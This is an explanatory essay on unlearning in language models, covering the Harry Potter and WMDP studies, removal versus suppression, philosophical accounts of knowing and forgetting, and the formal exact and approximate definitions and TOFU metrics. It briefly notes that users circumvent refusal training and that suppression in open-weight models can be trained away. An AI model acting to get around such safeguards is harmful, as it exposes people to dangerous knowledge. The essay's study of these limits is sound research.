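# Unlearning in Language Models: What It Means and When It Is the Right Response

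## What is unlearning in a language model, and what is it meant to solve?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove particular data, facts or abilities from a trained model without retraining it from the start. It matters for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers train them on text collected in bulk from the web, most of which nobody at the company has read. Complaints come after training, when someone finds that a model will recite a private address or a page of a novel, or can explain a step in making a weapon.

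The obvious remedy is to remove the offending text and train a new model, but this is usually too expensive. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) put the pretraining of Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, at over 184,000 hours of graphics processor time. They tried to make the same model forget Harry Potter by altering it, which took about one hour of processor time.

### How a model comes to hold information

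Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word. It computes these probabilities using numbers called weights, of which Llama 2 7B has about seven billion. Training sets the weights, and nobody writes facts into them directly at any stage. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, an algorithm works through a very large body of text, compares the model's prediction at each point with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller set of examples, which developers choose to teach the model a manner of responding or a task.

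A language model holds a fact as a shift in the probabilities of many predictions, not as a single entry such as "Harry Potter is a wizard". Eldan and Russinovich gave a model the words "Harry Potter studies" and recorded its probabilities for what came next. It gave 22 percent to "magic", 17 percent to "at", 9 percent to "the", and smaller shares to fragments such as "Div" and "Def", presumably the beginnings of Divination and Defence Against the Dark Arts. After 120 steps of their fine-tuning, "magic" had fallen to zero and "the" had risen to 57 percent. The model also uses the weights behind such shifts for grammar and for text about schools and other boys named Harry.

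A database administrator can find a customer's row and delete it. But in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a critique by computer scientists and lawyers, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress that nobody can cleanly locate a training example in a model's weights and cut it out. Developers can delete examples from the training data as they would rows from a database, but only before training.

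A model's output also depends on the prompt. A model can use what the user types without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Bogen and colleagues imagine a developer who retrains a model without one person's records. A user then enters that person's address and demographic details, and the model produces a correct guess about the person's health because it has learned from the records of similar people.

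Safeguards also depend on who controls the weights. People can use a hosted model only through its developer's service, so the developer can screen prompts and answers and can replace the model at any time. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, so a user can try to remove a safeguard by training the model further. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models.

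Unlearning requires deciding what a model should lose and what it should keep. The forget set is the collection of training examples whose influence should be removed. The retain set contains the examples, or the abilities, that should be preserved. But a request may not specify any examples. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that a fact or capability may derive from records that nobody can identify, and that a forget set assembled for convenience can miss some of them. This difficulty did not arise for most of the history of unlearning.

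### From single examples to whole topics

That history begins well before language models. *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning* (Cauwenberghs and Poggio, 2000) dealt with support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that draws a boundary between two classes of examples. Only the examples on or near the boundary, or on its wrong side, determine where it runs. The paper showed how to add one example at a time and still reach the exact solution. The same procedure could be reversed to remove an example, which gave exactly the classifier that training without it would have produced. Cauwenberghs and Poggio called this "decremental unlearning". They wanted it for estimating how well a classifier would do on new data, not for privacy. The standard method they had in mind leaves out each example in turn and checks whether the classifier still gets it right.

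The privacy motive came from European law. Article 17 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the GDPR, gives individuals a right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" on any of several grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing. Exceptions include freedom of expression, public health and scientific research. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, says this right works well where a company keeps its records in order, as when Google removed links from its search index, but that lawmakers did not have machine learning in mind. Researchers nonetheless took the right to cover trained models, an interpretation that is still disputed. The forget set was at least clear in principle, since it consisted of the records of the person who asked.

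In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich tried to remove a larger target, the whole fictional world of Harry Potter, by fine-tuning a model towards the generic continuations that someone unfamiliar with the books might give. The original model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger, while the altered one completed it with "a talking cat and a dragon". Scores on general tests fell only slightly, such as from 0.577 to 0.560 on Hellaswag, a test of everyday inference. They wrote that they had effectively erased the model's ability to recall the material, and invited others to look for remnants.

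Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, found that some knowledge of Harry Potter remained after unlearning. Of the responses to ten prompts, two mentioned Harry Potter by name and two more came close, one of them with a villain called "Voldemar Grunther". Ten informal prompts cannot measure how much knowledge survived, but they are enough to refute a claim of complete erasure. Another response correctly traced the word "muggle" to the Harry Potter books but credited the books to Terry Pratchett. The original model had named J.K. Rowling, so the fine-tuning seems to have damaged the link between the books and their author while leaving the link between "muggle" and the books intact.

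Dangerous knowledge became a target for unlearning in 2024, when *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of multiple-choice questions for measuring it. The published version has 3,668 questions. *ICCU* (2026), a later paper on unlearning through prompts, counts 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions are proxies because a public list of questions about how to build weapons would itself help people build them, so the experts who wrote the set asked about precursors to the truly dangerous information, components of it and closely related topics. A method succeeds on WMDP if it lowers a model's score there without changing its scores on general tests.

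Li and colleagues note that a high score on the benchmark does not prove a model dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine what it knows. They infer from a low score that a model probably lacks the knowledge. That inference is fair for an ordinary model but much weaker for one that has just been trained to do badly on exactly such questions. The benchmark is still in use, and models without such training do well on it. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four openly available models answered between 78 and 86 percent of the biology questions correctly, where guessing would give 25 percent.

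### Four demands

People now ask for unlearning to address at least four complaints that have little in common, as an example request for each shows.

One use of unlearning is to remove personal data, such as when a woman withdraws her consent and asks a developer to delete her phone number. The forget set is every training document that contains the number, though finding them all is laborious and it can be unclear what belongs in the set. For photographs, Bogen and colleagues ask whether a family picture counts, or one in which she is in the background. Retraining without those documents would address a complaint about consent, but it would not guarantee that the model never prints the number, because a model that has learned what phone numbers look like might generate hers by chance.

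A music publisher, by contrast, wants a model to stop reproducing the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up". For *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) searched a collection of text used to train language models and found pieces of that song in at least 147 documents. Its words also appear in a Python file and in a newspaper's review of a sandwich. The publisher doesn't object to a model that can answer questions about who sang the song or what it is about. Copyright law would give little support to a publisher who did, because it protects the wording of a work and not the facts in it. So Jha and colleagues test separately whether a model can still answer questions about a work's content, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep.

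Their results suggest that a request this narrow is hard to meet. They chose forget sets by keyword search, applied one unlearning method to six models, and counted the passages that each model was at least 0.1 percent likely to continue word for word. The count fell by an average of 21 percent for the works in the request and by 23 percent for works that nobody had complained about.

Unlearning is least suited to falsehoods. Suppose a man asks that a model stop falsely telling people he was convicted of fraud. If the story came from a mistaken newspaper article, the developer can at least put the article in the forget set. But the model may have made the story up. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) observe in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of the field, that an invented falsehood arises from the way a model's associations combine, so there is no training example to delete.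 The man may also want more than forgetting. Bogen and colleagues note that Virginia's consumer data law provides for correction as well as deletion, and correction means replacing the falsehood with something true.

The last demand concerns hazardous knowledge, for instance that a model be unable to guide someone through reconstructing a dangerous virus. Nobody owns this data. The request comes from the developer or a government, and it concerns what third parties might do. Li and colleagues argue that refusal training is not enough because users find prompts that get around it, whereas a model that lacks the knowledge cannot reveal it even when such a prompt works. They also concede that knowledge of attacks, especially in cybersecurity, is useful to defenders, and they propose that approved users keep access to the unaltered model. Drawing up a forget set is harder than for the phone number,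 since the ability to work out how to make a toxic molecule may draw on patterns from a great deal of ordinary chemistry.

### Removal, suppression and the word "unlearned"

Two kinds of change to a model can appear to meet these demands. Removal takes the information out of the weights. Suppression stops the model from producing the information, whether or not the weights still hold it. Bogen and colleagues built their critique on this distinction, though they tie removal to the training data, so they see training a new model without the information as the sure way to remove it. They count filters on a model's answers, and most of the fine-tuning called unlearning, as suppression. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) suggests how such fine-tuning can fall short. The main body of a model turns a prompt into internal numbers, and a final component turns those numbers into words. If the final component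 stops responding to a fact, the model's answers change while the main body still holds the fact.

Researchers disagree about which unlearning demands require removing information from a model and which require only a change in its behaviour. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) suggest that data protection law may require removal, while suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge. Liu leans the same way, treating the unlearning of private and copyrighted material as taking back access, which may require proof. Liu says one can be more lenient with dangerous or outdated knowledge, because developers want these edits and no law compels them. Shankar and colleagues nearly reverse this order, holding that hazardous knowledge needs the deepest forgetting and copyright needs only a change in behaviour.

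I think the disagreement comes from having different people in view.

Ren and Liu consider a claimant to whom the developer owes some assurance, while Shankar and colleagues consider an attacker who will try to extract the information. For hazardous knowledge in an open-weight model, the attacker is surely the more relevant concern, since suppression lasts only until somebody trains it away. The case for settling for suppression is much stronger with a hosted model, whose weights stay with the developer.

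The sentence "the model has unlearned X" is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that the model is as it would have been if X had never been in the training data, that the weights do not contain the information, or that the model does not produce X when people ask for it. Shankar and colleagues rank similar notions from suppressed behaviour, through weakened internal representations, to "true forgetting", by which they mean equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set. They find no method that achieves true forgetting.

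The ladder is a little misleading, because one claim can be true without the others. A model retrained without the woman's phone number has the right history but may still print the number. A number that appeared once in the training data may have left no trace in the weights, even though the model trained on it. The woman's complaint about consent concerns the model's history, the publisher's complaint concerns its behaviour, and the worry about the virus concerns its weights, at least for open-weight models.

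The Harry Potter experiment shows how easily different claims about unlearning can be confused. Eldan and Russinovich aimed to approximate a model retrained without the target text, which concerns the model's training history. They announced a result about what the model could recall, and supported it with completions and next-word probabilities, which measure behaviour. Shostack's prompts count against the claim about behaviour. They also count against any claim that the weights had lost the information, because the question about muggles did not contain the answer. They do not settle the claim about history, because a model trained on everything except the novels would still have had reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles in its training data, and would very likely know what a muggle is.

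## What is it for a model to know something, and to forget it?

After Eldan and Russinovich altered their model, it could still connect the word "muggle" with the Harry Potter books. Whether it still knew what a muggle was depends on what counts as knowing, which philosophers have long disputed. Their accounts differ most over people who fail to state a fact, because people fail for different reasons.

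Suppose a quizmaster asks four people who the fifth president of the United States was. The answer is James Monroe. Ana never learned it. Ben learned it at school, but nothing of it remains in his memory. Chloe also learned it, but can't recall it until somebody mentions that the name sounds like James Madison. Dan knows the answer but doesn't say it, because he has promised to let the children win.

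When a language model fails to answer a question, the failure alone doesn't show why. The fact may never have been in its training data, or unlearning may have removed it. The model may still know the fact but need a different prompt to produce it, or it may have learned to decline such questions in refusal training.

### Encoding and retrieval

The account of knowing closest to the practice of unlearning is functional, meaning that it defines knowing by what a system can do with information. Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025) hold in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?* that an AI system knows X if and only if it has encoded X in a way that lets it retrieve, reproduce or act on X under appropriate conditions.

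Under this definition, the system must have encoded X and must be able to retrieve or use it. A model that prints a woman's phone number by pure chance therefore does not know the number, and a pattern in the weights that could never affect any output is not knowledge either. Dan knows that Monroe was the fifth president, but Ana and Ben do not. Aslam and colleagues describe a model behind a filter much as one would describe Dan, as knowing something but not acting on it, and they deny that this is forgetting in the strict sense.

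It is harder to say whether Chloe knows the answer, because the definition does not specify which conditions are appropriate. She knows it if answering after a hint counts, but not if she has to answer a plain question. However, Ana, who never learned the fact, could also say "Monroe" if told that the president shared a surname with the star of *Some Like It Hot*. Chloe's correct answer after a hint is therefore good evidence that she knows the fact only if the same hint would not have helped Ana.

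The same problem arises for models. If the appropriate conditions include only direct questions, a model that has learned to refuse them counts as knowing nothing about the topic, but if they include any amount of further training, a model counts as knowing everything it could be taught. A usable standard has to lie between these extremes, and much of the disagreement about whether a model has unlearned something is about where to set that standard.

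Aslam and colleagues also separate knowledge from information. Knowledge has to be accurate, whereas information is anything, true or false, that a model encodes and that might change what a user thinks. They imagine a model that repeats a false accusation of fraud against a man called Dorian, which it picked up from anonymous posts. Strictly speaking, the model cannot know that Dorian committed fraud, since he didn't, but it has encoded the accusation, and Dorian wants it removed. So an unlearning request can concern things that no model could know, and "knowledge" in this field often loosely means whatever a model has encoded.

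### Packed glasses and dead wires

A different tradition explains knowledge and belief as dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, and a thing can have it even if those circumstances never arise. A glass sitting safely in a cupboard is still fragile. As Mumford (1998) puts it in *Dispositions*, to have a belief is to be disposed to behave appropriately in certain circumstances. Gilbert Ryle made this approach famous in the 1940s, and Eric Schwitzgebel has since defended a version that includes dispositions to think and feel as well as to act. On this view, Dan's knowledge consists in what he would do, such as noticing if a child answered "Jefferson" or betting on Monroe if there were money in it.

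The approach is attractive for language models because it doesn't require anyone to find a fact among billions of weights. But it needs an account of what a disposition is, and the obvious one fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Ryle accepted what is now called the simple conditional analysis, on which a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C came about. For example, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if someone struck it. Philosophers have found several kinds of cases in which one half of this definition is true and the other is false, and each kind has a counterpart in language models.

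Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird used the example of a fragile glass in protective packing. If someone struck the glass, it would not break, yet it seems as fragile as it was before it was packed. Johnston called the packing a mask. A filter that blocks a model's answers before they reach the user is a mask in this sense. *On Dispositional Masks* gives the case of a glass in bubble wrap that nobody ever drops, where the wrap is a mask even though it never prevents a break. Likewise, a filter can mask what a model would say about a virus even if no user ever asks.

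C.B. Martin's counterexample is a dead electrical wire connected to a device, an "electro-fink", that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and instantly makes it live. The wire passes the test for being live, because it would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, but it is dead until it is tested. Someone who checks whether a model still knows about a virus by training it on papers about that virus risks the same mistake, because the training may teach the model what the test then finds. Martin's device can also work in reverse, making a live wire go dead whenever a conductor approaches. A company could similarly replace a hosted model with one that knows less about viruses whenever a prompt mentions them.

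A thing can also pass the test because of outside help. David Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive noise when struck, and a man nearby who hates styrofoam and tears the dish apart when he hears the noise. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. Lewis answered that a fragile thing has to break through a direct and standard process, and the man's intervention isn't one. Similarly, Ana would pass without knowing the answer if she looked up the fifth president on a phone under the table, and so would a model that found the answer through web search or read it in the user's prompt.

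Not everyone accepts that these cases refute the simple analysis. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen maintain that the packed glass isn't disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. Lewis objected to this kind of move in the case of the wire, arguing that a thing's dispositions depend only on its own make-up. An exact duplicate of Martin's wire that is not attached to any device is plainly dead, and since the two wires are alike in themselves, the original must be dead too. Lewis was not quite consistent about this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he was willing to treat the packed glass much as Choi and Gundersen do, although an unpacked duplicate would certainly break when struck.

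For language models the duplicate is real, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model has an exact copy of the weights without any filter the developer puts in front of its own service. Lewis's account fits that case well. Users of a hosted model only ever deal with the equivalent of the packed glass, the model with its filter, so it is more natural to follow Choi and Gundersen and describe the two together.

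Refusal training makes the case harder because it changes the weights themselves, as if the packing that protects a glass were part of the glass. *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* reports that philosophers disagree about whether something inside an object can mask or remove one of its dispositions. Choi sees no clear difference between the plausible examples and the absurd ones, and so rejects them all. But Dan's promise to the children is internal to him, so if Choi is right, it can't mask his disposition to answer the quizmaster. The awkward result is that Dan doesn't have that disposition while he means to keep the promise.

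Yet Dan obviously knows the answer. The best reply is that knowing something involves many dispositions, and his promise affects only one of them. He would still wince if someone said "Jefferson", and he would tell his wife the answer on the way home. Likewise, a model that refuses direct questions about a chemical might still use what it has encoded to correct a mistake in a student's notes or translate a paper on the subject. Asking only direct questions therefore tests just one of the model's many dispositions.

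### Traces

Dispositional accounts describe what someone who knows a fact would do, but they don't explain why. On a third account, the explanation is a stored trace of the fact, and knowing the fact requires one. Hermann Ebbinghaus gave an early argument for traces in *Memory* (1885). He wrote that when we try to recall an idea and succeed, it would be absurd to suppose that the will had created it out of nothing, so it must have been present somewhere in the meantime. He compared this to inferring the existence of stars below the horizon.

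The argument works well for Chloe. The remark about Madison did not contain the name Monroe, so the name must have come from her. On this account, she had the required trace all along. So did Dan, and his silence does not change that. Ana never had the trace, and Ben no longer has it.

It is hard to say what a trace would be in a language model. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) consider a definition on which a model knows whatever is in its "knowledge bank", an idea they connect with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's picture of the mind as containing boxes of representations. They found no research that identified such a component in a language model. A defender of traces can accept that, since a trace could be spread over many weights that also have other functions. The trace would still be a fact about the weights, and a model could have it without showing it in conversation.

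Human memory may not be a store of separate records either. *Forgetting* (Frise, 2018) cites research suggesting that memory takes experiences apart, discards some of the pieces and builds something new when we remember. If so, between learning a fact and recalling it, we keep an ability to rebuild the fact rather than a copy of it. The storage account then starts to resemble the functional one.

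A trace also seems insufficient for knowledge. Suppose an injury left Chloe's trace of Monroe intact but cut it off so completely that no hint or amount of study could ever help her use it. It would be strange to say she still knew who the fifth president was. An equally isolated trace in a model's weights could not help anyone build a weapon, though it might still trouble the woman who withdrew consent to the use of her data.

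### Why a dangerous skill is not a list of facts

So far we have discussed knowing that something is the case. Ryle distinguished this from knowing how to do something, such as swim or tie a shoe. Fierro and colleagues set knowing how aside when they apply definitions of knowledge to language models, but it matters a great deal for hazardous knowledge. People fear that a model will help somebody make a biological weapon, which takes skill.

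Someone can memorise a laboratory's written procedure for growing a virus and still fail to grow it. A competent virologist can also recognise when the cells look wrong, guess which step caused the problem, and tell which instructions are safe to ignore. A language model doesn't do the physical work, but it may be able to do the part that people do in words, such as diagnosing a failed experiment from a description. In cybersecurity, a model can do all of the work itself, because the work consists of writing and running code. The multiple-choice questions in WMDP mostly test whether a model can pick out a correct statement, which is at best indirect evidence that it has these practical skills.

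The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* describes psychological research in which people kept sophisticated skills after severe damage to their memory for facts. Michaelian (2010), in *The Epistemology of Forgetting*, suggests that the memory behind skills arguably does not store information, so losing a skill is probably different from forgetting a fact. Language models may not be built the same way, but the human case gives us reason not to assume that a model loses a skill when it loses the statements people use to describe it.

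Some philosophers deny that knowing how is a separate kind of knowledge. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that to know how to swim is to know a fact, namely that a certain way of moving is a way for you to swim. If they are right, a dangerous skill is in principle a set of facts, but this would be little help to anyone drawing up a forget set. A virologist may know that *this* is the way to carry out a procedure and still be unable to write down what "this" is. Whether or not Stanley and Williamson are right, deleting the documents that state the facts may leave the skill in place.

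### Losing the trace and losing access to it

People say that Ben and Chloe have both forgotten who the fifth president was. Ben's memory trace is gone, while Chloe's remains but she can't access it. Michaelian distinguishes these two cases as the permanent elimination of a trace and its inaccessibility, which may be temporary.

Michaelian, relying on a review by the psychologists Robert Bjork and Marc Vanhuele, argues that Chloe is the typical case, although ordinary talk treats memories as if they fade, which would make Ben typical. People recognise "forgotten" items far more often than chance would allow, relearn them faster than new ones, and often recall them once something restores the original circumstances. This would be hard to explain if the items had gone. But the two kinds of forgetting usually feel the same, as Bernecker (2018) points out in *On the Blameworthiness of Forgetting*,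 so Ben and Chloe might both sincerely report that their minds are blank.

Bernecker connects this distinction with two theories of why people forget. In the decay theory, memory traces weaken with time, and a trace that has disappeared cannot be recovered. In the interference theory, earlier or later learning obscures a trace, but the right cue may bring it back. Interference has better experimental support, partly because decay is hard to isolate. Other things always happen as time passes, and experimenters can rarely rule out that those things caused the forgetting.

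An instruction to forget can make a memory inaccessible. In experiments on directed forgetting, people study a list of words, and the experimenter then tells half the people to forget it and the other half to remember it. Everyone studies a second list and then tries to recall both. Those told to forget recall fewer words from the first list (11 percent fewer in one study that Bernecker describes) and sometimes more from the second. In another study, people told to forget recalled about 24 percent fewer events from their previous week. Psychologists take the pattern as evidence that the instruction inhibits retrieval and leaves the words in memory. The experimenters could not have distinguished this from erasure by counting recalled words alone.

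Philosophers disagree about how inaccessible a fact must be to count as forgotten. Michaelian counts a fact as forgotten when someone cannot retrieve it in response to the relevant cues around them. Frise thinks this is too strict, because people also forget things they could have retrieved but didn't. Someone who fails to remember a phone call at noon has forgotten it, even if a slightly better reminder would have brought it to mind.

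Frise proposes three conditions. Someone forgets a thing at a given time if they have learned it, they fail to bring it to mind from their own memory, and either they intend to bring it to mind or it is inaccessible to them. By this test, Ben and Chloe have forgotten the fifth president. Dan hasn't, because the name is in his mind, and neither has Ana, because she never learned it. On this account, Chloe is forgetting the answer while still knowing it. Frise accepts this and argues for it with a quiz question about Monroe. Someone who has the name on the tip of their tongue can already rule out Madison, which would be odd if the knowledge were gone.

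Frise's broader notion of forgetting fits unlearning poorly. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may fail to state a fact on one attempt and state it on the next. If a single failure counted as forgetting, a model could forget a phone number and remember it again moments later. A person who asks a company to make its model forget something wants at least Michaelian's condition, that the information stays inaccessible when somebody tries to retrieve it.

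Whether forgetting requires prior learning is a substantive question, because the answer depends on whether unlearning is something that happened to a model or a condition the model is in. Aslam and colleagues put a system that never learned X in the same category as one that has forgotten X exactly, because no difference remains between them, but Frise holds that only the second has forgotten anything.

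### What relearning reveals

Even if Ben and Ana both fail with every hint, how fast they relearn the material can show whether Ben has anything left. Ebbinghaus used this test to measure what survives of a memory that a person can no longer recall. He reasoned that if something survives, relearning the material should take less work than learning it the first time.

In 1879 and 1880 he tested this on himself. In most of his 163 tests he learned eight series of thirteen nonsense syllables by heart, until he could recite each series twice without a mistake. He waited for anything from twenty minutes to a month and then learned the same series again to the same standard. The measure he derived is called savings:

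savings = (time for first learning − time for relearning) ÷ time for first learning

*Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) illustrates savings with a list that takes 25 repetitions to learn and 20 to relearn a day later. The savings are five of the 25 repetitions, or 20 percent. Savings of 100 percent would mean that the person had forgotten nothing, and savings of zero would mean that the earlier learning made no difference.

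Ebbinghaus saved 58 percent of the work of relearning after about twenty minutes, a third after a day and a fifth after a month. The loss was fast at first and then so slow that he expected the effect to vanish only after an indefinitely long time. He described what remained as "hidden but yet existent dispositions", which combines two of the accounts of knowing. The savings are hard to explain unless the first learning left something behind, whether or not he could still recite any of the syllables.

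Murre and Dros report a forgetting curve of much the same shape as Ebbinghaus's. Joeri Dros spent about 70 hours learning and relearning similar lists of Dutch-sounding syllables, and his savings were 32 percent after a day. After 31 days, however, they were only 4 percent, against 21 for Ebbinghaus. This may be partly because Dros became slower at learning lists of any kind as the experiment went on. Correcting for that raises the figure to about 14 percent. Relearning time therefore depends both on how much of the old memory is left and on how quickly the person would learn the same material from scratch.

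The method also fails when the material is very easy to learn, as Murre and Dros point out. Someone who can learn any list in one reading would need one reading the first time and one reading a month later, whether they had forgotten the list within ten minutes or still remembered all of it, because relearning also begins with a reading. The quiz question has the same problem. Anyone can learn "James Monroe" in one reading, so Ben would relearn it no faster than Ana would learn it, even if he had kept a trace. To test for a trace, we would have to give Ben something harder that he had also studied at school, perhaps all the presidents in order, and compare his time with that of a similar person who had never seen the list. Researchers who retrain a language model to see whether "unlearned" information comes back quickly are measuring savings, so they need the same comparison, with a similar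 model that was never trained on the information.

### The objection that models know nothing

Experts disagree about whether language models know anything. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, about the language models of 2024. Among the philosophers, 54 percent said that the models did not know anything and 11 percent said that they did. Among the computer scientists, 31 percent said no and 34 percent said yes. Few in either group thought that only humans could know things, so their doubts were about language models in particular.

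There are serious reasons to doubt that a language model knows anything. Most traditional definitions treat knowledge as a kind of belief, and it is far from clear that a system trained to predict words believes anything. Linda Zagzebski's definition, the most popular with the philosophers in the survey, also requires that the belief arise from intellectual virtue, which includes aiming at the truth. If a model has no beliefs or aims, it has no knowledge to lose, and "unlearning" is a misleading name for adjusting software.

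Aslam and colleagues avoid the objection by not requiring belief or any other mental state. They define knowing operationally, so a model knows a phone number if it has encoded the number and can produce it. This is a weak sense of knowing, and it is hard to see why a searchable database would not also know its contents. But the complaints that lead to unlearning do not require a stronger one. The woman whose number a model prints has the same grievance whether or not the model believes the number is hers.

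Richer definitions of knowledge are a liability here because they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model, as an experiment by Fierro and colleagues shows. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, whether platypuses are mammals, and it answered yes. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. One definition, derived from the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, requires a true belief, belief in whatever follows from it, and no belief that contradicts it. By that definition, the model did not know that platypuses are mammals. Another definition requires a justified true belief, and by that one the model did know, because it could explain correctly why platypuses count as mammals despite their eggs.

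If the sentence about platypuses were instead a step in making a nerve agent, the model would not know the step by Sartwell's standard, but it would still give the step to anyone who asked. A developer who adopted that standard could make a model "forget" the step by getting it to contradict itself about something related, without removing the dangerous answer. A stricter definition of knowing makes it easier for a model to count as having forgotten. The thin functional definition is a more demanding test of unlearning, because under it a model still knows the information if it can produce it by any fair route.

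## Has a model unlearned its data if it matches one that never saw them?

The classical definition of machine unlearning compares the altered model with a retrained reference, which is a model trained from the start without the forget set. The altered model has unlearned the set if nobody can tell the two apart. The reference never saw the documents, so nothing in it can come from them, and a model that matches it ought to be equally free of them. This definition does not refer to knowledge, so it avoids the dispute about whether models know anything.

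### Exact and approximate unlearning

Training starts from random weights and shuffles the examples, so two runs on the same data give different models. There is therefore no single retrained model for an unlearned model to match. The definition instead compares how likely retraining and unlearning are to produce each possible model.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define exact unlearning as follows. Let D be the training data, F the forget set, and R the rest of D. Training on R gives a model, Θ_R, that varies randomly from run to run. An unlearning procedure takes F and a model trained on all of D, and returns an altered model, Θ′. Unlearning is exact if Θ′ and Θ_R have the same probability distribution for every D and F.

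Retraining from scratch without the data meets this standard by definition. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, describe SISA, an exact method that needs less computation. The developer splits the data into separate portions, trains a model on each, and combines the models' answers. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model whose portion contained it. But the developer has to plan for this before training, and Bogen and colleagues note that nobody can apply such methods to an existing model such as Llama 3 405B.

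Approximate unlearning allows the two distributions to differ a little. A widely used version comes from Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, who adapted it from differential privacy, a standard for analysing data without exposing any individual's record. It has two parameters, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). Let S be any set of models, such as those that would print a certain woman's phone number when a user asks for it. Unlearning is (ε, δ)-approximate if, for every such set,

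P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ

P(retrained model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model is in S) + δ

Here P is a probability over the random choices in training and unlearning, and e is about 2.718. If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and unlearning is exact. If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105, so neither probability can exceed 1.105 times the other, plus δ. If 2 percent of retrained models would print the woman's number and δ is zero, then between 1.81 and 2.21 percent of unlearned models may print it. The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 5 the factor is about 148, so almost any percentage of unlearned models could print the number.

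The other parameter, δ, allows for rare failures. Without it, the definition would require that an unlearned model never do anything that no retrained model would do. δ has to be tiny, because a procedure that retrains properly 99 times in 100 and leaves the model unchanged the other time satisfies the definition with δ = 0.01.

The condition is powerful because S can be any set of models. The models that fail a given test form such a set, so the guarantee covers every test, including those nobody has invented yet.

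Requiring the unlearned weights to be numerically close to retrained ones is not enough, because a small difference can still reveal that an example was in the data. Guo and colleagues show this with a simple model that has one weight for each possible training example, where the weight is zero unless the example was in the data. An unlearning method might shrink one of these weights almost to zero, making the model very close to the retrained one, but anyone who sees that the weight is not exactly zero can tell that the example was there. Their own method moves the weights to approximately where retraining would have put them, and relies on random noise, added during the original training, to hide the remaining difference. They proved that it works for linear models, which are far simpler than language models. Bogen and colleagues report that nearly all methods with such proofs were designed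 for older kinds of machine learning and do not carry over directly to models that generate text.

### Scoring a model against its reference

Nobody can train a language model thousands of times with the forget set and thousands of times without it to verify the two inequalities. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) offer a rough substitute in *TOFU*, now a standard benchmark. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, then fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors don't exist, a model can have learned about them only from this fine-tuning. Producing the retrained reference therefore takes little compute, since only the fine-tuning has to be repeated, without the chosen authors.

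The benchmark's main score, forget quality, starts from a number called the truth ratio. For each question, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of the correct answer and five similar answers that are false. The truth ratio is

truth ratio = average probability of the false answers ÷ probability of the paraphrased correct answer

where each probability is adjusted for the length of the answer. A model that knows an author's birthplace might give the true answer a probability of 0.5 and the false ones an average of 0.05, for a ratio of 0.1. For a model that has never heard of the author, the ratio should be nearer 1. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning makes the exact wording of an answer especially probable, and they want to detect a model that has lost the wording but still favours the truth.

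Forgetting 20 authors gives 400 truth ratios for the unlearned model and 400 for the reference. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two collections by finding the value at which the share of ratios below it differs most between them. The test converts this gap into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both collections came from the same distribution. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) defines forget quality as this p-value, while *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) uses its base-10 logarithm, so a p-value of 0.01 becomes −2. On either scale, a higher score means a smaller gap.

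This score usefully penalises forgetting too much. If an unlearning method makes the correct answer much less likely than the false ones, the ratios rise far above the reference's and the score falls. It should fall, because a model's conspicuous avoidance of an answer suggests that the answer is correct.

However, a high score is weaker evidence than it looks. A large p-value means only that the test found no difference, and differences are hard to find in small samples. With the 40 questions about two authors, the largest gap must reach about 0.30 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, compared with 0.10 for 400 questions. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* also found that forget quality depends heavily on whether the calculation uses the paraphrased or original wording of the correct answer. The score compares one unlearned model with one retrained model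 on one kind of question, whereas the definition concerns all the models that might have resulted and every test of them. Even by this lenient measure, none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried in 2024 unlearned effectively.

### Should anything else be called unlearning?

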